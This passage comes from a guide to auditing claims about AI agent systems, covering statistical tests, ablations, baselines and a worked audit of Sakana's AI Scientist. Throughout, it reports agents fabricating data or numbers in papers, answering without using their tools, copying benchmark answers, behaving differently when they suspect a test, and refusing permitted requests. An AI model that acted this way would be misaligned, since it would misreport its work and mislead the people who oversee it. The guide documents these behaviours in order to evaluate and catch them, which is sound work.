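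| Behavioural-textual divergence | Politely declines a request outside its scope | Calls to tools that match no declared skill | Sets the agent's whole trust score to zero |
| Parametric override | Answers a question about today's weather in Tokyo with general remarks on the climate | No tool call | Sets the score for that probe to zero |

The second pattern is the best argument for keeping logs, because anyone who read only the reply would have given it full marks.

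An auditor can partly fill the gaps in this method. An agent that never used its weather tool would give AgentTrust no normal pattern to compare with, so the auditor should also check the in-scope logs against the code. AgentTrust excludes runs in which a tool returned an error, on the grounds that the error reflects the service, not the agent. But an agent that invents the weather after a failed call is misbehaving, and only a separate test would catch it. AgentTrust also tests only single exchanges, and Red Hat gives no figures for how often AgentTrust's verdicts are right.

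Red Hat acknowledges that using one language model to judge another is circular, since both may make the same mistakes and a hostile agent could write replies that exploit the judge's known biases. Judges can also be inconsistent. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made each comparison three times and picked the same winner every time in 76.3% of cases. The auditor should use ordinary code to check whatever it can, such as whether the agent called a tool. For the rest, a person can label a sample of perhaps 100 replies without seeing the judge's scores. Comparing the labels with the scores shows how often the judge passes bad replies and fails good ones.

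### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose the documentation claims a 95% success rate and the system passes 18 of 20 runs. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with this result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. It includes the claimed 95%, so the result doesn't refute the claim, but it also includes 75%, so it can't confirm the claim either. To confirm it, the auditor needs an interval that lies entirely at or above 95%, which takes 73 successes in 73 runs or at least 197 in 200. Refuting the claim can be much cheaper. With 16 successes in 20, the interval ends at about 92%.

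This formula assumes that the runs are independent. If twenty reports have thirty citations each, the 600 citations are not independent, because a report that misreads one source may get five citations wrong at once. The auditor should calculate the share of correct citations in each report and base the interval on how much the twenty shares vary.

For a prohibition, the auditor hopes to see no violations at all. If n independent runs produce none, the highest violation rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

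1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Sixty clean runs are therefore still consistent with a failure rate of almost 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

People who use a system every day need it to work repeatedly. If each run has a 90% chance of success, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. For a 95% chance of eight in a row, each run needs a 99.4% chance of success.

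That calculation assumes all tasks are equally hard. A system that always succeeds on nine kinds of report and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, yet someone who needs only the first nine kinds never sees a failure. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor repeats each task n times, counts the successes c, and estimates the chance that k runs of the task all succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

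where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks per run and had a pass^5 of 15.5%. If all tasks had been equally hard, pass^5 would have been about 0.5%, so this agent was dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

With few runs, pass^k is easy to misread. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But 2.2% is the chance that eight runs picked at random from those ten are all successes. One more success would have raised it to 20%, and if the agent's true success rate were 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 17%. The auditor should average pass^k over many tasks and run each task well over k times.

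### Whether a component contributes

A README that lists a critic implies that the critic improves the reports. The usual check is an ablation, in which the auditor runs the system with and without the critic. Thirteen of the 18 papers that Li and Storhaug reviewed included an ablation.

Suppose the auditor saves 100 drafts from the invented report system and has a person mark each as acceptable or not. The critic and writer then revise every draft, and the same person marks the revised drafts without knowing which version is which.

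| | Acceptable after the critic | Not acceptable after the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable before | 58 | 5 |
| Not acceptable before | 12 | 25 |

The share of acceptable reports rises from 63% to 70%. Only the 17 reports that changed category bear on whether the critic helps. If it made no difference overall, each of these would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like 17 tosses of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5, in either direction, is

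2 × [C(17, 12) + C(17, 13) + … + C(17, 17)] ÷ 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 ÷ 131,072 ≈ 0.14.

In an exact McNemar test, a result this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven, so the test doesn't establish that the critic helps. It doesn't show that the critic is useless either, since the change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 15. With the same proportions in 200 reports (24 repaired and 10 spoiled), the probability would fall to about 0.02.

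The five spoiled reports are worth examining separately, because an average hides them. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark of biology questions, counts how many answers improved and how many got worse after researchers added a critic at the end of the analysis. With one model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the critic improved weak answers but made strong ones worse. In *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026), removing the critic lowered the overall score by only 0.5 points. Precision fell by 3.0 points but recall rose by 1.6, so the critic had been rejecting some correct answers along with the false ones.

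Giving a critic more to check can also reduce accuracy. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a system that tests hypotheses on medical images. When its critic checked plans and interpretations as well as code, the accuracy of the system's verdicts fell by 4.9 points, partly because the critic raised spurious objections and the lead agent then labelled testable hypotheses untestable.

A report may improve after criticism only because the writer got a second attempt. To check this, the auditor replaces the critic's objections with irrelevant ones, such as objections to a different report of similar length. If the reports improve just as much, the content of the real objections contributed nothing.

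*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) used this control on a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each copy received part of the evidence needed to choose among four candidates. The debate found the right candidate 18% of the time, compared with 8% for a vote among copies that couldn't communicate. When each copy instead received messages about a different question, the figure was 25%, the same as guessing, so the gain over voting doesn't show that the content of the messages helped. The runs with irrelevant messages used about 50% more tokens, so the comparison isn't exact. A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time.

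The auditor can also measure the critic by giving it work whose quality is already known. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, did this for ten agents that check their own work on command-line tasks. They found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment and scored it with the official grader. The agents almost always checked their solutions, so the claim "the agent verifies its work" would be true of all ten, but they detected only 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired about half of those. When a check found no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

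Components of an agent system often depend on each other, so removing them one at a time doesn't show how much each contributes. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), an optimised harness raised a small model's success rate on security tasks by 36.1 points. Removing only the new instructions lowered the rate by 35.5 points, removing one editing tool lowered it by 20.2, and removing the memory notes lowered it by 17.8. With the losses from removing each of two other tools, the total is about 101 points, nearly three times the whole gain. An instruction to keep working until a tool confirms the fix, for example, helps only if the agent can edit the code. A developer could truthfully report any one of these losses, but adding them together would overstate the components' combined effect.

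Adding components to a bare harness gives a different view. *Beyond the Model* (2026) tested this on ProgramBench, where agents write whole programs from scratch:

| Added to a minimal harness | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents designed for the task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| A set of structured tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Compression of old context | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All six components | +7.37 | +6.21 |

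General-purpose subagents also lowered the score with both models. A system that "uses subagents" could therefore be better or worse for it, depending on what the subagents are for.

### A single agent with the same budget

A team of agents makes more model calls than a single agent, so it may do better just because it uses more computation. Only one of the 18 papers in Li and Storhaug's review compared its system with an existing agent system. Most used older techniques or a model with a simple prompt as the baseline.

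Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single attempt by one model, and the study also reported a baseline that drew several answers from one model and typically took a vote. In 53 of the 123, the multi-agent system no longer won when compared with that second baseline. The nine studies aren't a random sample, since six set out to check multi-agent claims sceptically. Most of the 53 wins over a single attempt were also small enough to be noise.

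For a fair comparison, the auditor has to measure what the team uses. In a debate where K agents answer over T rounds and read each other's latest messages, one run uses about as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers, where r is the reply's share of the tokens in one ordinary call. Five agents and three rounds make 15 calls. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, rereading raised the cost to that of about 22 separate answers. To show that a team helps, the single model must get at least as large a budget as the team. To show that it doesn't, a single model that does as well on the same budget or less is enough. Reports can't be put to a vote like multiple-choice answers, so here the single model would write several reports and then make one more call to choose the best.

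Comparisons of single agents with teams have given conflicting results. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same number of reasoning tokens and found that single agents matched or beat teams. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that teams did better at matched budgets, and that the best design had one model combine the answers of several others.

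Differences between tasks may explain much of the disagreement. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four team designs in 260 configurations, using the same tools, prompts and computing budget. A team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, a team of independent agents did 70.0% worse. Developers of a report system can't assume the first result applies to them unless their reports divide up in the same way.

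*At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested a team with almost the same roles as the invented system. It compared a planner, executor and critic with a single executor on 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation. The team solved 76.9% of the tasks and the single agent 75.4%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent didn't, and the single agent solved seven that the team didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.80). The "equal inference cost" in the title refers to the budget for optimising the prompts. During the test, the team made 1.8 times as many calls as the single agent.

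The planner ran 537 times and the critic 163 times, so anyone reading a run log would have seen that both were active. All three roles used the same small seven-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might make better use of the roles.

### Memory, refusals and prohibitions

To test a memory claim, the auditor needs a task that the system can complete only by using its memory, because a good model may succeed at ordinary tasks without remembering anything. In one session, a user tells the report system to give all prices in Swiss francs without decimals. In a later session, the user requests a new report and doesn't mention prices. The auditor compares the reports produced with the note in the store, with an empty store and with a store full of irrelevant notes. If Swiss francs appear only in the first, the stored note changed the report, which is the claim in row 9. The auditor should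 also check that the francs disappear after the user switches to euros, and that one client's preference never appears in another client's report.

Whether memory improves results is a separate question. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) reports an average score of 83.09 with memory and 77.34 without it. This kind of comparison needs to define exactly what "without memory" means. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), the researchers hid stored observations from the model but let the code that checks its actions keep using them, so they measured only the benefit of showing the observations to the model. They also defined in advance which errors each component should prevent and counted those errors, which is more informative than a change in the overall score.

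Testing a refusal claim means measuring both the share of forbidden requests that the agent refuses and the share of permitted requests that it completes, because an agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the first measure. Both groups should include requests close to the line between forbidden and permitted, and the auditor checks the tool log to confirm each refusal. Repeating the tests matters here too. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents know when to continue an analysis, change course or stop. On one of its three groups of tasks, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts.

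A 98% success rate would be excellent for writing reports but alarming for keeping files private. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that causes a catastrophe one time in a hundred. For a prohibition, the auditor should report the number of violations, how bad each was, and the number of runs in which the agent had a real opportunity to commit one, so a run in which the agent had no access to files does not test row 10.

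To test row 10, the auditor puts an invented phrase, such as a made-up company name, into a file and searches all outgoing traffic for it. The auditor chooses tasks based on the list of routes from the code audit. One task needs a web search about the file's contents, another uses a plugin, and a third makes the program crash so that it sends an error report. An agent could paraphrase the contents, which the search would miss, so the auditor also lists every address the system contacted and reads what it sent there.

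### Weaknesses of behavioural tests and their remedies

A test's results depend on the tasks chosen for it. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), removing a component called the exit gate did not hurt a small model's performance on the tasks that the researchers had used during development. On tasks they had held back, the share of runs that delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%. *Asclepius* (2026), which describes a harness for clinical agents, found that the component that gave the largest gain across all tasks was not the best one on the held-back tasks. The remedy is to draw tasks from real requests, in roughly the proportions users make them, and keep some that neither the developers nor their tools have seen.

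Graders sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official graders of several benchmarks and found such errors in 27 of one benchmark's 82 tasks. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, but none marked as successes. The agent had succeeded in 16 of the 150, and another seven had impossible tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a machine without a battery.

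Reading the test environment's code can reveal what a grader fails to check. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark in which an agent's attempt to write to a patient's record changes nothing. The harness checks only that the request is well formed and then reports success, and the grader accepts that report as evidence. An auditor who has seen such code will inspect the record itself instead of relying on the reported success.

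Before using a grader, the auditor should try it on good answers, bad answers and good answers with one part missing. Afterwards, a person should read a sample of both its passes and its failures, because prepared cases tend to be easy. In *Back to Basics* (2026), two graders for web tasks were each at least 98% accurate on 549 test cases, but they agreed on only 93.1% of the results from real agents.

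An agent that can search the web may find the test online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of exposure: search results that reveal the benchmark's name, pages that contain the source of a question, and pages that give the answer. The auditor can write new tasks, keep them offline and search the logs for visits to pages about the test. The auditor can also check directly for copying by supplying the correct answer in some runs and a similar wrong one in others, as *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) proposes. If the agent's answers follow whichever value it received, a high score on a public benchmark may reflect copying.

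Models can often recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer.

It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others, though the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The auditor can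 make tests look ordinary by using real file names, realistic requests and a workspace with some history. Comparing the results with logs from actual use also helps, as does reporting separately any runs in which the model mentions being tested.

An auditor can test for rare events by finding their triggering conditions in the code and setting them up. Relying on repeated runs is less practical, because ruling out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 clean ones. If an upload happens only after a failed request at the end of the month, the auditor can change the clock and make a request fail. Retry loops can be tested the same way. *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 agent frameworks on the same benchmarks. Twelve scored within about a point of each other, and the worst failures came from the harness. One framework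 spent $1,434 in a day because it kept retrying after it failed to extract an answer. An auditor who finds a retry without a limit can feed that code a reply it can't read and monitor the spending.

Rabanser and colleagues systematically test how agents handle such faults by making tools time out or return errors, renaming fields and rephrasing requests. They then divide the agent's success rate under these conditions by its normal success rate. A ratio of 0.6 would mean that the agent succeeds only 60% as often under these conditions as it normally does.

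Each test result applies only to the version tested. In *Beyond the Model*, the harness OpenHands beat a minimal harness by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet. On ProgramBench, by contrast, only the newest models consistently benefited from a complex harness. An auditor therefore can't predict whether a new model will make the critic more or less useful. The auditor should keep the tasks and pass rules, and rerun the tests of the highest-ranked claims whenever the model, prompts or tools change. Those tests should also run on a schedule, because a hosted model can change without notice.

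## Giving a verdict on each claim: the AI Scientist as a worked case

Once the auditor has traced and tested the claims, each row of the list needs a verdict. Six verdicts are enough for most audits:

| Verdict | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | Code, a run log or a measurement that is incompatible with the claim |
| No support found | A recorded search of the code, prompts, settings and test results that turned up nothing in the claim's favour |
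| Implemented | A trace link to code or a prompt that the audited configuration uses |
| Exercised with a real model | The log of at least one complete run in which the system did what the claim describes |
| Shown under stated conditions | Enough runs to meet a pass rule written beforehand, on tasks of the claimed kind |
| Not checkable | A note of what is missing, such as a definition of "autonomous" or access to the server |

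A passing test that uses a mock supports only the verdict "implemented". That is enough for a claim that something exists, or a claim that the system can't do something when the code blocks every way of doing it. A claim that a critic detects false citations needs the verdict "shown under stated conditions", and the verdict should include those conditions, for example "detected 46 of 50 planted false citations in market summaries of under twenty pages".

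A claim marked "No support found" may still be true, and the verdict changes if the developers point to something the search missed. An auditor who can't choose between two verdicts usually has two claims in one row and should split the row.

### Why the verdicts don't add up to a score

A single score can hide a serious failure, even though people who commission an audit often ask for one number. If nine of the ten claims about the invented report system held and row 10 failed, the system would score 90% despite sending clients' documents to strangers.

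The score would also depend on how the auditor divided the sentences. Splitting "writes reports" into separate rows for introductions, tables and conclusions would add three easy successes, and a single missing memory store would count as three failures, in rows 7, 8 and 9. "Not checkable" has no sensible numerical value. Counting it as zero treats a vague sentence like a false one, and leaving it out rewards developers for being vague. It is better to list the verdicts by rank, so that the reader sees row 10 first.

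### Recording the reasoning

A second auditor can't see from a verdict alone how the first one reached it. Engineers in dangerous industries deal with this by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

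The same structure works for a capability claim. The claim is the statement being checked, the evidence is what someone observed, and the argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim. Writing out the argument helps auditors see which claims the evidence supports. For example, forty critic calls in a run log are good evidence that the critic runs, but they don't show whether it improves the reports. Auditors are tempted to leave out the argument because it seems obvious at the time.

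*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints. Nearly every verdict on an agent's behaviour should take the second form. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that some doubt typically remains even when much of a safety case is well supported, so the record also needs an entry for that doubt. A few lines for each important row of the claim list are enough, although safety engineers often draw the whole argument as a diagram.

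### The AI Scientist and its claims

The AI Scientist is an open-source agent system that the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released in August 2024. It proposes ideas for machine learning research, writes and runs the experiments, writes a paper about the results and reviews it. It is a good worked case because its developers made large claims, published the code and described many of its faults, and because outsiders then ran it.

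Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, asked it to find ways for recommender systems to use less energy. They gave it a simple recommendation algorithm, a small set of film ratings and two ideas of their own as examples. It added ten ideas, which made twelve in total. The model was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, now long out of date, so these verdicts are history and apply only to that configuration:

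| Claim | What decided it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It automates the entire research lifecycle | Reading the announcement | Contradicted |
| Given a template, it gets from an idea to a finished paper unaided | Running it | Exercised with a real model |
| A paper costs about $15 | Running it and adding up the bills | Shown under stated conditions |
| It discards ideas that are too similar to existing work | Running it on known ideas | Contradicted |
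| It rates each idea | Running it | Exercised with a real model |
| The ratings affect what it does next | Following the ratings through the system | No support found |
| Its experiments test the ideas it proposes | Running it, then reading the code it wrote | Contradicted |
| Its papers report only real results | Running it, then comparing papers with results | Contradicted |
| It reviews generated papers with near-human accuracy | Reading the developers' evidence and running the reviewer | No support found |

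### Autonomy and cost

In its announcement, Sakana AI calls the AI Scientist the first comprehensive system for "fully automatic scientific discovery". Further down the same page, the company explains that the system starts from a code template that people provide. An auditor could therefore have narrowed the claim without opening the repository.

Beel and colleagues found out how much work the template involves only by using the system. They had expected to start from a prompt alone, but they had to write a program that trained and tested the recommendation algorithm in the format the AI Scientist requires, along with a plotting script, a task description and the example ideas. Building the template took 15 hours, installing the system took 5, and thinking up ideas, reading the output and refining the results took about 10 more.

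A bachelor's student did the programming. The paper calls the setup time a lower bound because a typical user would have more expertise, but users with more expertise should be faster. Once the template was ready, the system turned seven of the twelve ideas into manuscripts and reviewed them without further help.

The cost claim holds up. Beel and colleagues paid OpenAI $42 for all seven manuscripts, including the failed experiments, or $6 per manuscript. The price depends on the model and on how many attempts fail. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied the release, reports costs that work out at about $20 per paper with GPT-4o and $9 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

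The $6 excludes electricity and labour. The evaluators spent about three and a half hours per manuscript, not counting installation. At $20 an hour, that labour would cost about $70, more than ten times the cost of the model. Most of those hours went into the template, so a larger batch from the same template would have needed less work per paper.

### The novelty check and the ratings

Lu and colleagues write that a literature search allows the system to discard any idea too similar to existing work. The model writes keyword queries for Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, reads up to ten results for each query and can search up to ten times before it decides. Code performs the search, but the judgement of whether an idea is too similar is prompt-delegated.

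When Beel and colleagues ran the check, it labelled all twelve ideas novel. The count alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o labelled 136 of 154 ideas novel in Lu and colleagues' own runs, and at that rate it would label twelve in a row novel more than one time in five. Beel and colleagues also mention in a footnote that the system had rejected some ideas in earlier tests, so it doesn't label every idea novel.

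The content of the twelve ideas is more informative. One was micro-batching, a known technique for training models on small groups of examples. Another was e-fold cross-validation, which Beel's own research group had published in 2024. The evaluators had supplied that idea themselves, so it served as a planted test with a known answer:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The AI Scientist discards ideas that are too similar to existing work |
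| Argument | A working check would reject an idea that researchers have already published under the same name |
| Evidence | It labelled e-fold cross-validation novel, although Semantic Scholar lists papers with that term in their titles |
| Remaining doubt | One model and one research field; the system rejected some ideas in earlier tests |
| Verdict | Contradicted |

The system also rates each idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Beel and colleagues found that it never uses these ratings in later steps. Only a separate yes-or-no novelty label affects what happens to an idea.

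The ratings could still influence later ideas through the prompt. Lu and colleagues write that the model reads the archive of earlier ideas, including their ratings, before it proposes a new one. An auditor could test for this influence by replacing the ratings with random numbers and checking whether the later ideas change. Nobody has reported such a test, so the verdict is "no support found" rather than "contradicted".

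### Experiments and manuscripts

The AI Scientist writes new code for each idea, so reading the repository could not have revealed the faults in the experiments. An auditor has to run the system first and then read the code it wrote.

Five of the twelve experiments never worked, because the system couldn't repair its own coding errors. The developers, Lu and colleagues, did no better in their own runs with GPT-4o, where the experiments worked for 69 of the 136 ideas that had passed the novelty check.

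The e-fold experiment ran, but its result was worthless. Cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy by testing it on several portions of the data. The usual method, k-fold, fixes the number of portions in advance, while e-fold chooses a number, e, that saves computation without making the estimate unreliable. The AI Scientist planned to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but its code kept e at 2 throughout. It also didn't rerun k-fold for comparison, so e-fold appeared to perform better, which Beel and colleagues call impossible because the method can only save energy. The program finished without an error, so checking only for crashes would not have revealed these problems.

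Four of the seven manuscripts that Beel and colleagues read contained wrong or invented numbers. The developers, Lu and colleagues, write that an early version sometimes invented a whole table of ablation results, and that they resolved this by telling the system to include only results it had directly observed. The rule is therefore prompt-delegated. It may have stopped the invented tables, but it didn't keep false numbers out of these manuscripts. Ordinary code could enforce part of the rule by rejecting any number in a results table that doesn't appear in the run log.

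Lu and colleagues did compare one generated paper's main results table with the logs, and it matched exactly. But the same paper named the wrong graphics processors and described an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement". One manuscript in the later evaluation similarly presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a success for energy efficiency and didn't discuss the increase in memory use. Four manuscripts also had structural faults, such as missing figures or the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

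### "Near-human accuracy" in reviewing

Sakana AI's announcement describes a reviewer that can evaluate generated papers "with near-human accuracy". The evidence for this accuracy in Lu and colleagues' paper comes from 500 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2022, rather than from generated papers. The AI reviewer reached a balanced accuracy of 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in a separate study. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

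The 65% also depends on a score threshold. The reviewer gives each paper a score and a recommendation to accept or reject. Lu and colleagues obtained 65% by ignoring the recommendation and accepting every paper with a score of at least 6. When they followed the recommendation, balanced accuracy was 60%, and the reviewer rejected 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted.

Beel and colleagues tried the reviewer on ten human-written papers, five that a conference had accepted and five that it had rejected. The reviewer rejected nine of the ten. Beel and colleagues write that those nine included four papers the conference had accepted, but also that the only paper the reviewer accepted was one the conference had rejected, which would mean the reviewer rejected all five. If the count of four is wrong, the reviewer agreed with the conference on four of the ten papers. If the description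 of the one accepted paper is wrong, it agreed on six.

Ten papers are too few to measure accuracy in either case, but the nine rejections help explain the gap between the two studies. Such a sample would have at least nine rejections more than half the time at the error rates Lu and colleagues report for the reviewer's recommendation, but less than one time in fifty at the rates for the threshold of 6. Beel and colleagues probably counted recommendations, so their result can be right without refuting the 65%.

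The verdict for human-written conference papers is therefore "shown under stated conditions", and those conditions include the threshold. There is very little evidence on generated papers. The reviewer rejected all seven manuscripts, and Beel and colleagues thought that reputable conferences would probably do the same. But a program that rejects everything would have done as well, and the reviewer overlooked repeated text, missing sections and flawed results.

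### How far to trust the evaluation

The evaluation used one dataset, one research field, one template and one model. These limits hardly affect the verdict on autonomy, since every user of that version needed a template, but they matter a great deal for the rates it measured. With only seven manuscripts, the true share with false numbers could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 84%. Lu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better papers than GPT-4o, so another model might also have made fewer mistakes.

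The claims in an evaluation also need checking. The abstract of Beel and colleagues' evaluation gives 8% as the average amount of code added in each round of editing, but their results show that the first round added 8% and each later round less than 2%.

Sakana AI had disclosed several of the faults, warning in its announcement that the system can implement ideas incorrectly and make unfair comparisons. Lu and colleagues advise readers to check the code by hand before trusting a result and not to take the papers' scientific content at face value. The evaluation's findings on experiments and manuscripts therefore mostly confirmed what the developers had already admitted. An auditor should record any caveat published beside a claim. Even with these caveats, the phrase "fully automatic" is misleading, because many people read only the headline. Beel and colleagues argue that most readers would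 take the AI Scientist for a fully functional system.

Sakana AI doesn't appear to have published a reply to the evaluation. The closest thing to one concerns a different criticism, plagiarism. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for earlier work resembling 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased or heavily borrowed from existing work. According to Beel's research group, the Intelligent Systems Group (2025), the team behind the AI Scientist responded to plagiarism findings in a *Nature* news feature by arguing that many of the uncited overlaps were omissions of a kind common among human authors. That may be fair, but it doesn't address the failed experiments or the false numbers.

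### What later versions achieved

A second version followed in April 2025. Yamada, Lange and Lu (2025) write in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the system no longer depends on human-written code templates, and that it explores a tree of possible experiments, whereas the first version followed a single plan.

The user lovkush checked the claim about templates that same week in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?* and found that the prompt for generating ideas still told the model to start from "the provided codebase". However, the example code was generic, so users no longer had to write a specific experiment. The blogger, who admitted to having only skimmed the paper, concluded that the claim was literally false but that the new version could tackle a wider range of questions. The auditor would again need two rows, one for "needs no code from people" and one for "needs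 no experiment designed by people".

Before the April release, the team had submitted three papers generated by the second version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. One received an average score of 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold. Sakana AI announced this in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*. The word "Publication" is wrong, because the team withdrew the paper before it was published, as it had agreed to beforehand.

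*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and that the team judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. People also picked out the most promising outputs at each stage. One of their criteria was whether the code correctly implemented the idea, a check that the e-fold experiment would have failed. Nobody edited the papers, and without this selection the system would have produced the same three along with others. But the "one in three" success rate applies only to papers that people had already chosen.

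The 2026 paper also reports on a new automated reviewer. On papers from 2025, which the reviewer's model can't have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as the human figure. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers, so using it to filter papers would let many bad ones through. The first reviewer's recommendations had the opposite problem and would have filtered out many good papers. The developers also rely on the new reviewer for their finding that newer models write better papers.

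In a 2026 post about the paper, Sakana AI still lists weak ideas, trouble with complex code and inaccurate citations among the system's limitations. Luo and colleagues had separately found that the second version reported results on data it had made up. R&D World (2025) reports that another developer, the Autoscience Institute, claimed to have reached the peer-review milestone earlier, with several accepted papers by its research agent, Carl.

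### An audit statement

The verdicts need a short statement at the top of the report, so that nobody applies them to a system the auditor never examined. For the AI Scientist, it could read:

The evaluators ran the first release of the AI Scientist on their own machines, with access to the full source code, using gpt-4o-2024-05-13 and one template for recommender systems. They did not report the commit. Their evidence was twelve ideas, the code and manuscripts for the seven whose experiments ran, and automated reviews of seventeen papers. They found that the system writes complete papers for about $6 each in model fees, but it needs a template written by people, and four of the seven papers contained false numbers. They did not test other models, datasets or research fields, repeated runs of the same ideas, the reviewer with a score threshold, or any later version.
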